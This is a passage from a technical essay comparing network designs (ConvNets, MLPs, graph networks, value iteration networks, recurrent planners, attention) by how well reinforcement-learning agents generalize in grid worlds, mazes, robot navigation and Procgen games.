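Reveron-Fonseca then changed one thing at a time and tested the agents on unseen maps. Giving the MLP as many weights as the memory network made little difference. Giving it the number of elapsed steps brought it within 3.3 points of the memory network, because episodes ended after 32 steps and the reward shrank with time. The memory network had mostly been using its memory to track time. None of the networks in the 2018 swap had a memory, so this mistake can't have happened there, but the ConvNets and MLPs differed in more ways than Reveron-Fonseca's two networks did, and the comparison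 had fewer controls.

### Flipping adds noise

Some cells of the 2018 tables go against the prediction. At p = 0.4 with 10,000 levels, the MLPs scored 0.8 on held-out levels, against 0.5 for the ordinary ConvNets and 0.6 for the larger ones. At the same p, the MLPs also beat the ordinary ConvNets with 10 levels (−0.4 against −0.8) and 100 levels (0.0 against −0.3), and tied with them at 1,000. The larger ConvNets beat the MLPs with 10, 100 and 1,000 levels, so the MLPs' lead isn't consistent, but inductive bias doesn't explain why they would be ahead at all.

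If anything, ConvNets should keep a small lead at p = 0.4. A diamond that normally earns a point then earns one in 60% of levels and costs one in 40%. Before rescaling, its average value is

$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-1) = 1 - 2p,$$

which is 0.2 at p = 0.4, and it is the same in every cell of the room. So flipping doesn't replace "diamonds are good everywhere" with a rule such as "diamonds are good on the left". It keeps the position-independent rule and buries it in noise. At p = 0.5 nothing of the rule is left.

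Noise alone can remove a ConvNet's lead over an MLP. In *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) randomized some of the training labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks fit the noisy training data almost perfectly, and the test data had no noise, as in the mazes. With 20% of the labels randomized, a ConvNet classified 80.9% of the test images correctly and an MLP 51.8%. With 80% randomized, the ConvNet got 27.5% and the MLP 32.5%.

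The photographs had not changed, and ConvNets were still well suited to recognizing them. Li and colleagues confirmed this by training a linear classifier on the networks' internal representations, using a small set of correct labels. At most noise levels, the ConvNets' representations were more useful than the MLPs'. A ConvNet can therefore lose its lead in test scores while its bias still matches the task, and the gap between 0.8 and 0.5 in the mazes may be another example.

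Mori and Weber's analysis gives one way this can happen. They added random errors to the training labels and let the inputs at any two positions have correlation c. After long training at the same small learning rate, the ratio of the ConvNet's remaining error to the locally connected network's is approximately

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{ConvNet}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{local}}} \approx 1 + c\,(P-1)\sqrt{\frac{1+2T}{(1+T)^2 - (cT)^2}},$$

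where T measures the size of the weights in the network they are imitating. With P = 4, T = 1 and c = 0.5, the ConvNet's error is about 2.3 times the other's. A mistake in a shared filter repeats at every position, and with correlated inputs the repeated mistakes add up. Mistakes in separate filters partly cancel out.

This happens even though the task is ideal for shared filters. The ranking also depends on the learning rate. When Mori and Weber tuned it for each network and each length of training, the locally connected network did better in short runs with correlated inputs, and the ConvNet did better in long ones. Their analysis used random inputs, which look nothing like maze grids, and showed each example only once, so memorization played no part. It doesn't explain why the MLPs did better at p = 0.4, but it is another reason not to assume that a network's inductive bias has stopped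 matching the task when the network loses its lead.

Flipping also changes the size of the rewards. If both diamonds flip and nothing else does, the key is the only object left with a positive reward. Rescaling sets its reward to 2.1 and that of every other object to −21, which the training algorithm clips to −2. Training on flipped levels is thus harder for reasons unrelated to position.

The test at p = 0.5 has a more basic problem, which is that no network could do well on the held-out levels, because they kept the original rewards. The ConvNet's lead would have vanished even if it had come from easier training or another advantage unrelated to how rewards depend on position. The main evidence is therefore the ordinary mazes, where ConvNets generalize better than MLPs. This result comes from one environment, so it doesn't show that the advantage depends on the environment, as the explanation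 requires.

The swap also can't explain why generalization differs between kinds of maze. Objects have fixed values in BASIC, BLOCKS and TUNNEL, so a bias towards position-independent rewards suits all three equally well. Yet agents needed many more levels to generalize in TUNNEL than in BASIC. Perhaps ConvNets are less suited to the regularities in finding a way through corridors, but Zhang and colleagues did not train MLPs in BLOCKS or TUNNEL, so we can't compare the two networks there.

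### How firm the numbers are

Each figure in the tables is an average over the three of 20 jobs with the highest training returns, and none has an error bar. The learning rates came from a range whose largest value is 5,000 times its smallest. In ordinary mazes, where all the selected agents reached 2.1, the choice of the top three may have depended on tiny differences in training return.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) warns against reporting only the best few runs. In one of its experiments, researchers ran the same algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed so much that a standard statistical test would have indicated two different algorithms. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) advises that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim, and that even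 30 can be too few when a few runs differ greatly from the rest.

In the grid-world comparison, Reveron-Fonseca found that detecting a difference of 20 percentage points took 3 pairs of runs, 10 points took 11, and 5 points took 43. These figures apply to a fixed set of 64 test maps. Claims about new maps in general need more maps rather than more runs, because some maps are harder than others for every agent.

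By this standard, a lead of 0.4 out of 2.1 with 1,000 levels could well be real, but differences of 0.1 mean very little, especially since the tables round to one decimal place. The ConvNets also lead in all four rows without flipping, which adds some confidence, though this would happen about one time in sixteen if the two kinds of network were equally good.

### An experiment without these faults

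A better test would pair the ordinary mazes with the kind of environment sketched earlier, where a fixed map determines whether each object adds or subtracts a point in each cell. The same map has to apply in the held-out levels. If the level generator keeps only layouts in which exactly two of the four objects are worth a point, the best return stays at 2.1 and no rescaling is needed.

An agent can learn such a map if there are enough training levels to cover most of it. Each sign is one object in one cell, so four objects and 81 cells give 324 signs. A set of 1,000 levels contains 4,000 placements, so each sign appears about 12 times. With 100 levels, nearly a third of the signs never appear, and no network could learn them.

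Li and colleagues ran a supervised version of this test. They coloured one pixel pink in the top left part of each CIFAR-10 photograph and used its location as the correct label for both training and test images. Both kinds of network could learn the task perfectly, but the MLP needed far fewer examples. It also coped better when some of the training labels named the animal or vehicle in the photograph instead, a pattern that suits ConvNets. When half of the labels were misleading in this way, the MLP got 90% of the test images right and the ConvNet 68%. The ConvNet does better on ordinary photographs with few wrong labels, so changing the task reversed the ranking of the two networks, which did not happen in the 2018 experiment.

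Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) built a rotation rule into an agent's network in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*. Under this rule, turning the grid by 90 degrees turns the chosen action with it. On an empty grid, the agent did as well as the best alternative. The researchers then added fixed obstacles that did not appear in the agent's input. As the number of obstacles grew, its returns fell much faster than those of an agent without the rule. A wrong assumption about a few cells can cause errors well beyond them, because the agent estimates the value of each position partly from the values of the positions it leads to. However, the researchers measured how well agents learned a layout, not how well they did on new ones.

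The maze experiment should compare an MLP, a locally connected network and a ConvNet with the same depth and type of output layer. Comparing the last two isolates the effect of weight sharing. Because sharing also reduces the number of weights, the experiment should include a wider ConvNet with as many weights as the locally connected network. Each network needs its own learning rate, chosen on levels excluded from the final test. The results should include every run, with at least ten runs per condition and several hundred held-out levels. Recording which objects the agents take, and how often they run out of time, would separate failures to identify valuable objects from failures to reach them.

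Noise can then be varied separately, with the same flipping probability in both environments. If inductive bias is the right explanation, the ConvNet's lead over the locally connected network should shrink or reverse at every noise level when value depends on the cell. Repeating the comparison in TUNNEL would show whether the result is relevant to the differences between mazes.

A better experiment would still not provide a formal definition of a match. Zhang and colleagues found the relevant regularity by looking at their own mazes, where it was easy to see, and had no way to measure it in an environment not designed for the purpose. They suggested compatibility between the two biases as "a good direction" for studying generalization. But they wrote that a definition that was mathematically manageable and covered a wide range of real problems was "still an open problem". The proofs that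 came later apply to much simpler settings than theirs.

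## Other network designs compared in grid worlds and mazes

The 2018 swap compared only ConvNets with MLPs, in a single kind of room. Researchers have tried other built-in preferences in grid worlds and mazes: wiring for spatial relations, a planning procedure inside the network, memory, attention between objects, and a view that moves with the agent. Most were trying to build better agents rather than test inductive bias as an explanation, so some left training scores unequal and others didn't report them.

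### Spatial relations as labelled edges

A ConvNet with 3 × 3 filters passes information one cell further per layer, so relating two objects ten cells apart takes ten layers. Shallow ConvNets relate distant objects in their dense layers, which treat every position separately. In *Grid-to-Graph*, Jiang, Minervini and colleagues (2021) designed a network that uses explicit rules to determine which cells it relates directly.

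The method turns the grid into a graph. Each cell is a node, with a list of numbers describing its contents, and rules draw labelled edges between pairs of nodes. Four of the rules are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{right-adjacent}(a,b) &: \; x_a = x_b + 1 \text{ and } y_a = y_b\\
\text{left}(a,b) &: \; x_a < x_b\\
\text{aligned}(a,b) &: \; x_a = x_b \text{ or } y_a = y_b\\
\text{adjacent}(a,b) &: \; |x_a - x_b| \le 1 \text{ and } |y_a - y_b| \le 1
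\end{aligned}
$$

These mean, in order, that a is immediately to the right of b, that a is anywhere to the left of b, that the two share a row or column, and that the two touch in any direction. Of the 14 labels, eight are for immediate neighbours, one per direction, and four are for being anywhere to the left, right, above or below. The other two are "aligned" and "adjacent".

A graph network then updates the list of numbers x_a at every cell a:

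$$x_a' = \sigma\left( \sum_{r} \sum_{b \in N_a^r} \frac{1}{c_{a,r}} W_r\, x_b + W_0\, x_a \right).$$

N_a^r is the set of cells connected to a by edges labelled r, and c_{a,r} is its size. For each label r, the network averages the lists of the cells in N_a^r and multiplies the average by a weight matrix W_r. It then sums these results, adds a's own list multiplied by W_0, and applies a nonlinear function σ. All edges with the same label use the same matrix, so the choice of labels determines which edges share weights.

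If the designer keeps only the eight immediate-neighbour labels, each label connects a cell away from the border to exactly one other cell, so every c_{a,r} is 1. The sum then has nine terms, one for the cell itself and one for each neighbour, and it uses the same nine matrices at every cell, which makes it a 3 × 3 convolution.

The "somewhere" labels let a single layer register a bomb anywhere to the agent's right, which a small filter can't do. For example, an agent in the middle column of a 5 × 5 grid has ten cells to its right. If one of them contains a bomb, the average of the bomb numbers over those cells is 0.1. This average is the same whichever cell contains the bomb, so the layer can't register how far away it is.

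Jiang and colleagues tested this network in LavaCrossing, where the agent must reach a goal without falling into rivers of lava. The difficulty level is the number of rivers. They trained on newly generated maps with two rivers and tested on maps with one or three. They compared the graph network with a ConvNet and a Neural Logic Machine. The Neural Logic Machine is a network for learning logical rules, and it received the graph network's spatial relations as input. The three networks had similar numbers of weights, from 139,000 to 149,000. The table gives average returns over five training runs.

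| Network | Two rivers (training difficulty) | One river | Three rivers | Portals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 0.958 | 0.960 | 0.790 | 0.040 |
| Neural Logic Machine | 0.955 | 0.960 | 0.918 | 0.158 |
| Graph network | 0.958 | 0.960 | 0.942 | 0.096 |

The ConvNet and the graph network have nearly equal returns at the training difficulty, so it is fair to compare how much each drops with three rivers. The ConvNet's return fell by 0.168 and the graph network's by 0.016. Whatever the number of rivers, lava and gaps matter because of where they are relative to the agent and to each other.

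The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the edges, though, because the graph network also combines its cells differently before the dense layers. Jiang and colleagues did not test the two changes separately on three rivers. The Neural Logic Machine used the relations in another way and also performed well, at 0.918, which suggests that the relations help.

In the last column, the rivers have no gaps, and the agent can cross only through a portal that moves it to the other bank. For the two relational networks, the researchers added graph edges between paired portals. The ConvNet got no such information and could cross only by entering a portal by chance. The relational models' lead therefore reflects extra input as well as inductive bias, and all the agents nearly always failed.

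Jiang and colleagues also used a game in which the agent must pick the right weapon for a given monster. When the graph directly encoded which weapon beats which monster, both relational networks won 93.0% of games on the small training grid. When the agent had to combine several facts, such as a weapon's type and a monster's element, the graph network won 86.3% and the Neural Logic Machine 21.0%. The gap between the two networks therefore depends on the environment, but it reflects a difference in learning rather than generalization, because the Neural Logic Machine did poorly on the training grid itself.

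### The same pooling layer in five small games

The graph network uses max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each feature across the grid. The result shows whether a pattern occurs, but not where or how often. The ConvNet instead flattens its feature maps, which keeps the values at every position.

Jiang and colleagues compared the two treatments in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games on a 10 × 10 grid. They restricted the graph network to the eight neighbour labels, which makes its layers equivalent to a ConvNet's, and widened the ConvNet until its convolutional layers had as many weights as the graph network's layers. Max-pooling did better in Breakout and worse in Space Invaders, and the two were about equal in Seaquest, Asterix and Freeway.

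Max-pooling thus helped in Breakout and hurt in Space Invaders, as the inductive bias explanation requires. But the results are training curves, with no test on held-out levels, and they don't show which rule of each game accounts for the difference. Adding the longer-range labels, together with "aligned" and "adjacent", had a less mixed effect. It helped in Seaquest, Asterix and Space Invaders and hurt in none of the five games.

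### A planner inside the network

Finding a route has a regularity of its own. How good it is to stand in a cell depends on how good the cells one step away are, by the same formula everywhere. Value iteration, a classic planning method, applies that formula over and over:

$$Q_n(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_n(s'), \qquad V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a Q_n(s,a).$$

Here V_n(s) is the estimated value of cell s after n rounds, R is the reward, P is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose the goal has a fixed value of 1, all other cells start at 0, ordinary moves give no reward, and γ is 0.9. After one round, the cells next to the goal are worth 0.9, and after two, the cells one step further away are worth 0.81. An agent that always steps to the neighbouring cell with the highest value then reaches the goal.

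*Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) does this calculation with a ConvNet. On a grid, "move right" has the same effect in every cell, so one small filter per action computes the sum, and taking the maximum over actions gives the new values. The network repeats this step with the same weights, 10 times for an 8 × 8 grid and 36 times for a 28 × 28 grid. The designers fix the form of the calculation, and the network learns the filters and the reward map from data.

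The networks were trained to imitate shortest paths on 5,000 random maps and tested on new ones. The fully convolutional network in the table has a first filter large enough to span the whole map.

| Grid size | Value iteration network | ConvNet | Fully convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16 × 16 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28 × 28 | 97.0% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

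Besides planning, the value iteration network has the advantage of taking its output from the agent's own cell. The fully convolutional network shares this advantage but did barely better than the ConvNet on the larger maps.

Repeating the same weights in every round explains part of the network's lead over the ConvNet. When Tamar and colleagues gave each round its own weights, success on the 16 × 16 maps fell from 99.3% to 95.6%. The ConvNet reached 87.6%, so the change removed about a third of the 11.7-point lead, and the rest must come from other parts of the design. With a fifth of the training data, giving each round its own weights lowered success from 98.2% to 91.9%.

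When trained with reinforcement learning, the value iteration network solved 82.5% of new 16 × 16 maps, while the ConvNet solved 33.1% despite training for twice as many iterations. Tamar and colleagues gave no training scores for any of the grids, so it isn't clear how much of the ConvNet's failure was due to poor generalization rather than poor learning on the training maps.

They did report both scores for a task in which the agent pushes a particle past obstacles. The value iteration network's average final distance to the goal was 0.30 in training and 0.35 on new maps, compared with 0.39 and 0.59 for the ConvNet. The two networks' training scores differed, but the ConvNet's gap between training and new maps was also four times as large. The value iteration network had the further advantage of starting with filters set up for moves on a grid.

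*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) later compared the same two designs on 32 × 32 navigation grids and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. On the navigation grids, the value iteration network solved 80% of levels after a million steps, and the ConvNet solved 3%. After 10 million steps, they solved 97% and 90%. The ConvNet did better in Sokoban, where it solved 92% of test levels after a billion steps and the value iteration network solved 56%.

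This is close to the crossed test that the 2018 experiments lacked. A map with one value per cell works for plain navigation, where only the agent moves, but it can't represent Sokoban, where the value of standing in a cell depends on the positions of all the boxes. Guez and colleagues had described the design as well matched to grids with local moves.

The comparison has weaknesses. In Sokoban, the value iteration network had about 63,000 weights and the ConvNet about 2.1 million. The value iteration network also had to work out the agent's position from the image, while on the navigation grids it received the position directly. Most importantly, there are no training scores for either network in Sokoban, so the 56% may show only that the value iteration network couldn't learn the game. *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) removed some of the original design's assumptions. Its networks, trained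 by reinforcement learning on small maps, generalized to much larger ones and also learned to plan in worlds more complex than a fixed grid.

### Recurrent ConvNets that learn to plan

Guez and colleagues wanted to know whether a network needs a built-in planning method. Their design, DRC, is a ConvNet with memory that stores a set of numbers for every position on the board and updates them with small shared filters. The main version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, using the same weights each time. This design favours local rules that hold everywhere and that the network can apply repeatedly, but it doesn't specify what the repeated steps should compute.

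DRC solved 99% of both the navigation grids and the Sokoban test levels. A network with ordinary memory, which does not keep the board's layout, solved 74% in Sokoban, so memory alone doesn't account for DRC's result.

When training was limited to 10,000 Sokoban levels, the gap between training and test levels was 6.5 points for the main version and 33.5 points for a smaller one with a single layer and a single pass, but their training scores also differed. In a separate test, the two networks learned to imitate an expert. On small sets of levels they had similar training errors, but the larger network was more accurate on new levels. This test supports the role of inductive bias more directly, although the larger network also had about 300,000 more weights.

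DRC's behaviour resembled planning. The agents solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when the researchers made them wait a few steps before moving. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that this benefit appeared within 70 million training steps, then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones.

In 2025, two groups studied the internal workings of such networks. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple linear classifiers to predict from the agent's memory whether it would later push a box off each cell, and in which direction. These classifiers did far better than ones that used the picture of the board. Using the memory at one cell worked nearly as well as using the 3 × 3 patch around it, so the network seems to store its plan cell by cell.

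Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent uses these plans by changing them. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the agent's memory to mark the long route. Changes to the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size did so in 27.8% of cases for walking and 4.1% for pushing.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Some memory channels each represent one direction, and a high value in a cell means that a box there will move that way. Shared filters extend these planned paths one cell at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along a blocked path and erase its last steps so that another can form. When the researchers wiped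 the stored values of the 59 channels involved in paths, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

This finding connects planning with weight sharing. A box pushed to the right ends up one cell to the right, wherever it is on the board, and the filters store that rule once and apply it at every position. The rule can also work on other board sizes. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending filters by 1.4, which kept longer paths stable. The original filters evidently had the right rule, but at a strength suited to short paths.

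Neither study shows why the network plans in Sokoban and might memorize elsewhere. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a network without memory and in an agent playing a simplified Pac-Man, but did not settle whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. A checklist on emergent planning in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) covers much the same points, including search from both ends and several partial plans being extended in parallel.

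### Attention between distant objects

Some regularities don't depend on distance. In Box-World, a 12 × 12 room, the agent picks up coloured keys, and each key opens the lock of the same colour wherever that lock is. A box usually contains the next key, and the last box contains a gem. Each key works only once, so opening a wrong box makes the level unsolvable.

Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018), in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a network that compares every location with every other. It uses attention, which works as follows:

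$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt d}\right) V.$$

The network computes three lists of numbers for each location, which form the rows of Q, K and V. It takes the dot product of a location's row of Q with every row of K, and divides the resulting scores by √d, where d is the length of a row. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the location receives the weighted average of the rows of V. The formula doesn't include distance and is the same for all pairs of locations. In trained agents, the location of a game key gave most of its weight to the locks that the key could open.

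The control agent had convolutional layers in place of attention. Both trained on levels that needed at most four boxes.

| Levels | Attention | Convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Training difficulty | over 98% | under 75% |
| Six boxes | over 88% | 5% |
| Eight or ten boxes | over 88% | 0% |
| New key and lock pairs | 97% | 13% |

For the last row, the relevant pairs appeared in the training levels only in boxes that led nowhere, but the agent had to use those pairs to solve the test levels. The attention agent had learned something about matching colours in general.

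Training scores were far from equal, so the table exaggerates how much of the difference is due to generalization. Still, a lower training score can't fully explain why an agent that solves most training levels solves only 13% of levels with new pairs. The experiment can't show that attention is the only bias that suits Box-World. Guez and colleagues found that after 200 million steps, DRC solved about 80% of Box-World levels, the best convolutional network without memory about 50%, and the attention design under 10%. All three can eventually do well there. The path-extending filters that Taufeeque and colleagues described in 2025 show how local steps, repeated often enough, can link distant objects without attention.

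Attention's advantage also varied between games. In mini-games from the strategy game StarCraft II, Zambaldi and colleagues' attention agent scored 736 against the control's 602 when fighting two types of enemy, but 4,906 against 5,055 when collecting minerals and gas. Both agents were scored on the games they trained on.

### Changing the view and keeping the network

Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, trained one ConvNet design on six versions of the same picture. The versions differed in whether the picture was centred on the agent, rotated so that the agent always faced up, or centred and cropped to the agent's surroundings. The table shows the percentage of games won on training and test levels, averaged over three runs.

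| View | Simple Zelda | Zelda | Solarfox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 / 0.0 | 76.7 / 0.4 | 87.7 / 49.0 |
| Rotated | 100 / 70.5 | 81.0 / 1.1 | 29.5 / 1.5 |
| Centred | 100 / 3.8 | 78.7 / 1.0 | 87.0 / 86.1 |
| Centred, rotated | 100 / 49.0 | 75.0 / 0.9 | 74.0 / 55.1 |
| Centred, cropped | 100 / 14.9 | 66.7 / 5.2 | 95.7 / 90.7 |
| Centred, cropped, rotated | 99.9 / 62.9 | 65.7 / 22.0 | 85.5 / 86.4 |

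In Zelda the agent must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding enemies. Simple Zelda has no enemies or walls, and the key and door are always to the agent's left in training and to its right in testing. In Solarfox the agent collects diamonds and must avoid bullets and the edges of the map. The agents trained on only five levels each of Zelda and Solarfox.

The Simple Zelda column is the best-controlled comparison in these studies, because all six views gave a training score of about 100%, while test scores ranged from 0 to 70.5%. The view affects which rule the agent learns. In the original view, an agent can win every training level by always going left, but this fails on every test level. In the rotated view, it can turn until the key is ahead and then walk forward, which works whichever side the key is on.

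In the rotated view, the agent's own image at first turned with the rest of the picture, and the network used its pixels to tell which way was left. Ye and colleagues replaced the image with a plain square, and test scores improved in every experiment.

Centring the view made little difference in Simple Zelda but raised the Solarfox test score from 49.0% to 86.1%, while the training score barely changed, from 87.7% to 87.0%. Rotating an already cropped view added 48 points in Simple Zelda and 17 in Zelda. It lowered the Solarfox score by 4 points, which is within the spread between runs. The best view therefore depends on the game, and training scores were about equal in some of the comparisons. Ye and colleagues suggest that the agent in Solarfox mainly needs to know its distance from edges, bullets and diamonds. They offered this explanation after seeing the results, and had predicted only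 that agent-centred views would help in general. Results from a fourth game, Boulder Dash, don't help show which view is best, because agents won no more than 30% of its training levels with any view.

Work from 2025 builds the rotation rule into the network instead of applying it to the picture. Chang and colleagues, for example, tested this in a grid with hidden obstacles, where the rule did harm. A 2026 study of robots shows that an agent-centred view is not enough by itself.

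### One network, four kinds of map

Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Specialization*, trained simulated robots to drive to a goal using a laser scanner, which measures distances from the robot's position. Four generators produced the maps: one scattered obstacles in open space, one built mazes, one made networks of passages at odd angles, and one assembled tiles into warehouses, caverns and other layouts. Four specialist policies each trained on one generator's maps, and a fifth policy trained on maps from all four, for 100 million steps each. The table shows the success rate on 1,000 new maps per generator, averaged over three runs.

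| Trained on | Open | Maze | Passages | Tiles | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| Maze | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 | 66.8 |
| Passages | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Tiles | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 86.1 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

Every row uses the same network, and therefore the same inductive bias. In open space, driving straight at the goal and dodging small obstacles nearly always works, but the specialist that learned to do this collided in 96.7% of mazes. The combined policy matched or nearly matched each specialist on that specialist's maps, although only a quarter of its training episodes came from each generator. The network could therefore represent a policy that works on all four types of map, and the choice of training maps determined whether it learned one.

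Jestel and colleagues conclude that the diversity of generators matters most for generalization. Their results support this when the combined policy is compared with the specialists' average of 71.0%. But the combined policy was only 5.4 points ahead of the tile specialist, whose maps were already the most varied.

Mazes were still the hardest maps for the combined policy, and even the maze specialist failed in a quarter of them. The specialists' success rates on the training maps ranged from 75.1% to 99.5%, so a low score in mazes partly reflects poor learning.

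In a second experiment, the researchers gave the combined policy a recurrent memory, directions to the next few points on a planned route, or both.

| Policy | Open | Maze | Passages | Tiles | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, no directions | 99.7 | 70.3 | 97.4 | 93.3 | 90.2 |
| Memory | 98.7 | 81.0 | 98.1 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| Directions | 98.9 | 98.8 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 98.9 |
| Memory and directions | 98.9 | 97.0 | 99.6 | 97.6 | 98.3 |

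Memory added 3.3 points on average, with a gain of 10.7 in mazes and a loss of 1.0 in open space. This fits the idea that memory helps where the robot has to back out of dead ends. Memory no longer helped once the robot received directions. The comparison isn't exact because the policies with memory used different training settings, including longer stretches of experience per update and half as many parallel simulations. The dead-end explanation also fits a trial with a real robot, in which the policy without memory drove into the same dead end twice, while the one with memory tried two dead ends and then found the goal.

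Performance in these mazes depends on more than how well a network suits the task. A laser scanner can't see around corners, so a robot without memory often lacks the information to choose the right corridor, whatever its bias. The directions planned from a full map supply that information. Tamar and colleagues' ConvNets had the full map but solved only a third of new 16 × 16 grids after reinforcement learning. This result supports the idea that ordinary ConvNets are poorly suited to route-finding in TUNNEL, where the 2018 agents could also see the whole maze.

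## Why agents transfer better in some Procgen games than in others

Most of the grid worlds and mazes above are hard to compare because each came with its own agent, image format and training schedule. Procgen removes much of this problem. Its 16 games all use the same 15 actions and give the agent 64 × 64 colour images, so researchers can train the same agent on every game and see where it generalizes.

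### Sixteen games on one scale

In Fruitbot, a robot steers through gaps in walls, gaining points for collecting fruit and losing them for collecting other objects. In Bigfish, a fish must eat smaller fish and avoid larger ones. Starpilot is a shooting game. In Miner, a robot digs for diamonds among loose boulders. In Heist, the agent walks through a maze to reach a gem, collecting coloured keys that open locks of the same colour. CoinRun, Ninja and Jumper are platform games in which the only reward is for reaching a coin, a mushroom and a carrot, respectively.

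A seed determines each level's layout and artwork. At the easy setting, agents usually train on 200 levels for 25 million steps. At the hard setting, they train for longer on 500 or 1,000 levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced Procgen, reported that agents overfit small training sets in almost every game and needed up to 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In some games the gap was small only because the agents played badly on both the training and test levels.

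The games also pay very different rewards. A near-perfect agent earns about 64 in easy Starpilot and 10 in Heist, so a gap of two points is minor in one and large in the other. Researchers therefore convert returns to a normalized score:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}.$$

In easy Heist, R_min is 3.5 and R_max is 10, so a gap of 3.94 points normalizes to 3.94/6.5, or about 0.61. In easy Starpilot, R_min is 2.5 and R_max is 64, so a gap of 2.11 points normalizes to about 0.03.

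A normalized score of zero corresponds to R_min, the return of an agent that trained with its visual input blanked out. Trumpp and colleagues describe this score as random play, but random play does worse in CoinRun. R_min there is 5 out of 10, so an agent that sees nothing still completes about half of the easy levels, presumably by running and jumping to the right, where the coin always is.

The top of the scale, R_max, also varies between games. For most games it is the highest achievable reward, but for Starpilot and Fruitbot it is the score of an agent after eight billion training steps. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't represent the same level of skill in every game, so the scale is safer for comparing two agents on one game than for ranking the games by difficulty.

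### What a gap measures

In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Abhisek Keshari trained agents on eight games at the easy setting using PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy and is the usual choice for Procgen. Most runs lasted 8 million steps, but Keshari trained agents on three of the games for 25 million. Keshari also measured the random floor on the same levels as the agents. The table shows some of the results, with the floor for held-out levels.

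| Game | Steps | Random floor | Training return | Held-out return | Normalized: training / held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruitbot | 8 million | −2.66 | 24.10 | 22.89 | 0.76 / 0.72 |
| Miner | 8 million | 1.17 | 7.48 | 5.93 | 0.52 / 0.39 |
| CoinRun | 8 million | 3.28 | 5.74 | 5.72 | 0.15 / 0.14 |
| Heist | 8 million | 3.15 | 4.42 | 2.88 | 0.14 / −0.10 |
| Fruitbot | 25 million | −2.66 | 26.88 | 20.96 | 0.84 / 0.66 |
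| Starpilot | 25 million | 1.67 | 29.98 | 27.87 | 0.45 / 0.41 |
| Heist | 25 million | 3.15 | 6.94 | 3.00 | 0.53 / −0.08 |

At 8 million steps, Miner and Heist had almost the same gap, 1.55 and 1.54 points. But on new levels, the Miner agents scored five times as much as random play, while the Heist agents did no better than random. CoinRun's gap was close to zero, but this is little evidence about generalization because the agents had barely outperformed a blind agent on their training levels.

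Heist gives a reward of 10 for completing a level and nothing otherwise, so the completion rate can be calculated from the average return. Agents trained on Heist for 25 million steps completed about 69% of their training levels, compared with 35% for random play. On held-out levels they completed 30%, compared with 32% for random play. Agents trained on Fruitbot for 8 million steps transferred much better, with a held-out return more than 25 points above that of random play.

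Inductive bias is meant to explain why agents with similar training returns generalize differently. The closest example is Starpilot and Heist at 25 million steps. Normalized training scores are 0.45 in Starpilot and 0.53 in Heist, but held-out scores are 0.41 and −0.08, respectively.

The difference between Starpilot and Heist may come from how well each game matches the network's inductive bias. In Starpilot, an enemy is dangerous because of what it is and where it is relative to the agent, which suits the shared filters of a ConvNet. In Heist, the agent must find a route through a maze and collect keys in the right order, and ordinary ConvNets also did poorly at route-finding in experiments by Tamar and colleagues. But this explanation is post hoc, and the two games also differ in other ways, such as how hard they are to explore.

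### Sampling actions or taking the most probable one

In tests, agents commonly either sample each action from the policy's probabilities or always take the most probable action. The returns in the table come from sampling.

In Miner, Keshari's agents earned 5.93 on held-out levels when they sampled their actions and 0.60 when they took the most probable one. Random play earned 1.17, so the same networks scored well above random with sampling and below it without. This happened in all six runs. In Fruitbot, taking the most probable action scored higher, at 25.79 compared with 22.89 for sampling, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

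A possible reason is that an agent that always takes the most probable action can get stuck. If walking into a wall is slightly more probable than any other action, the agent will do it at every step, while an agent that samples its actions will eventually try something else.

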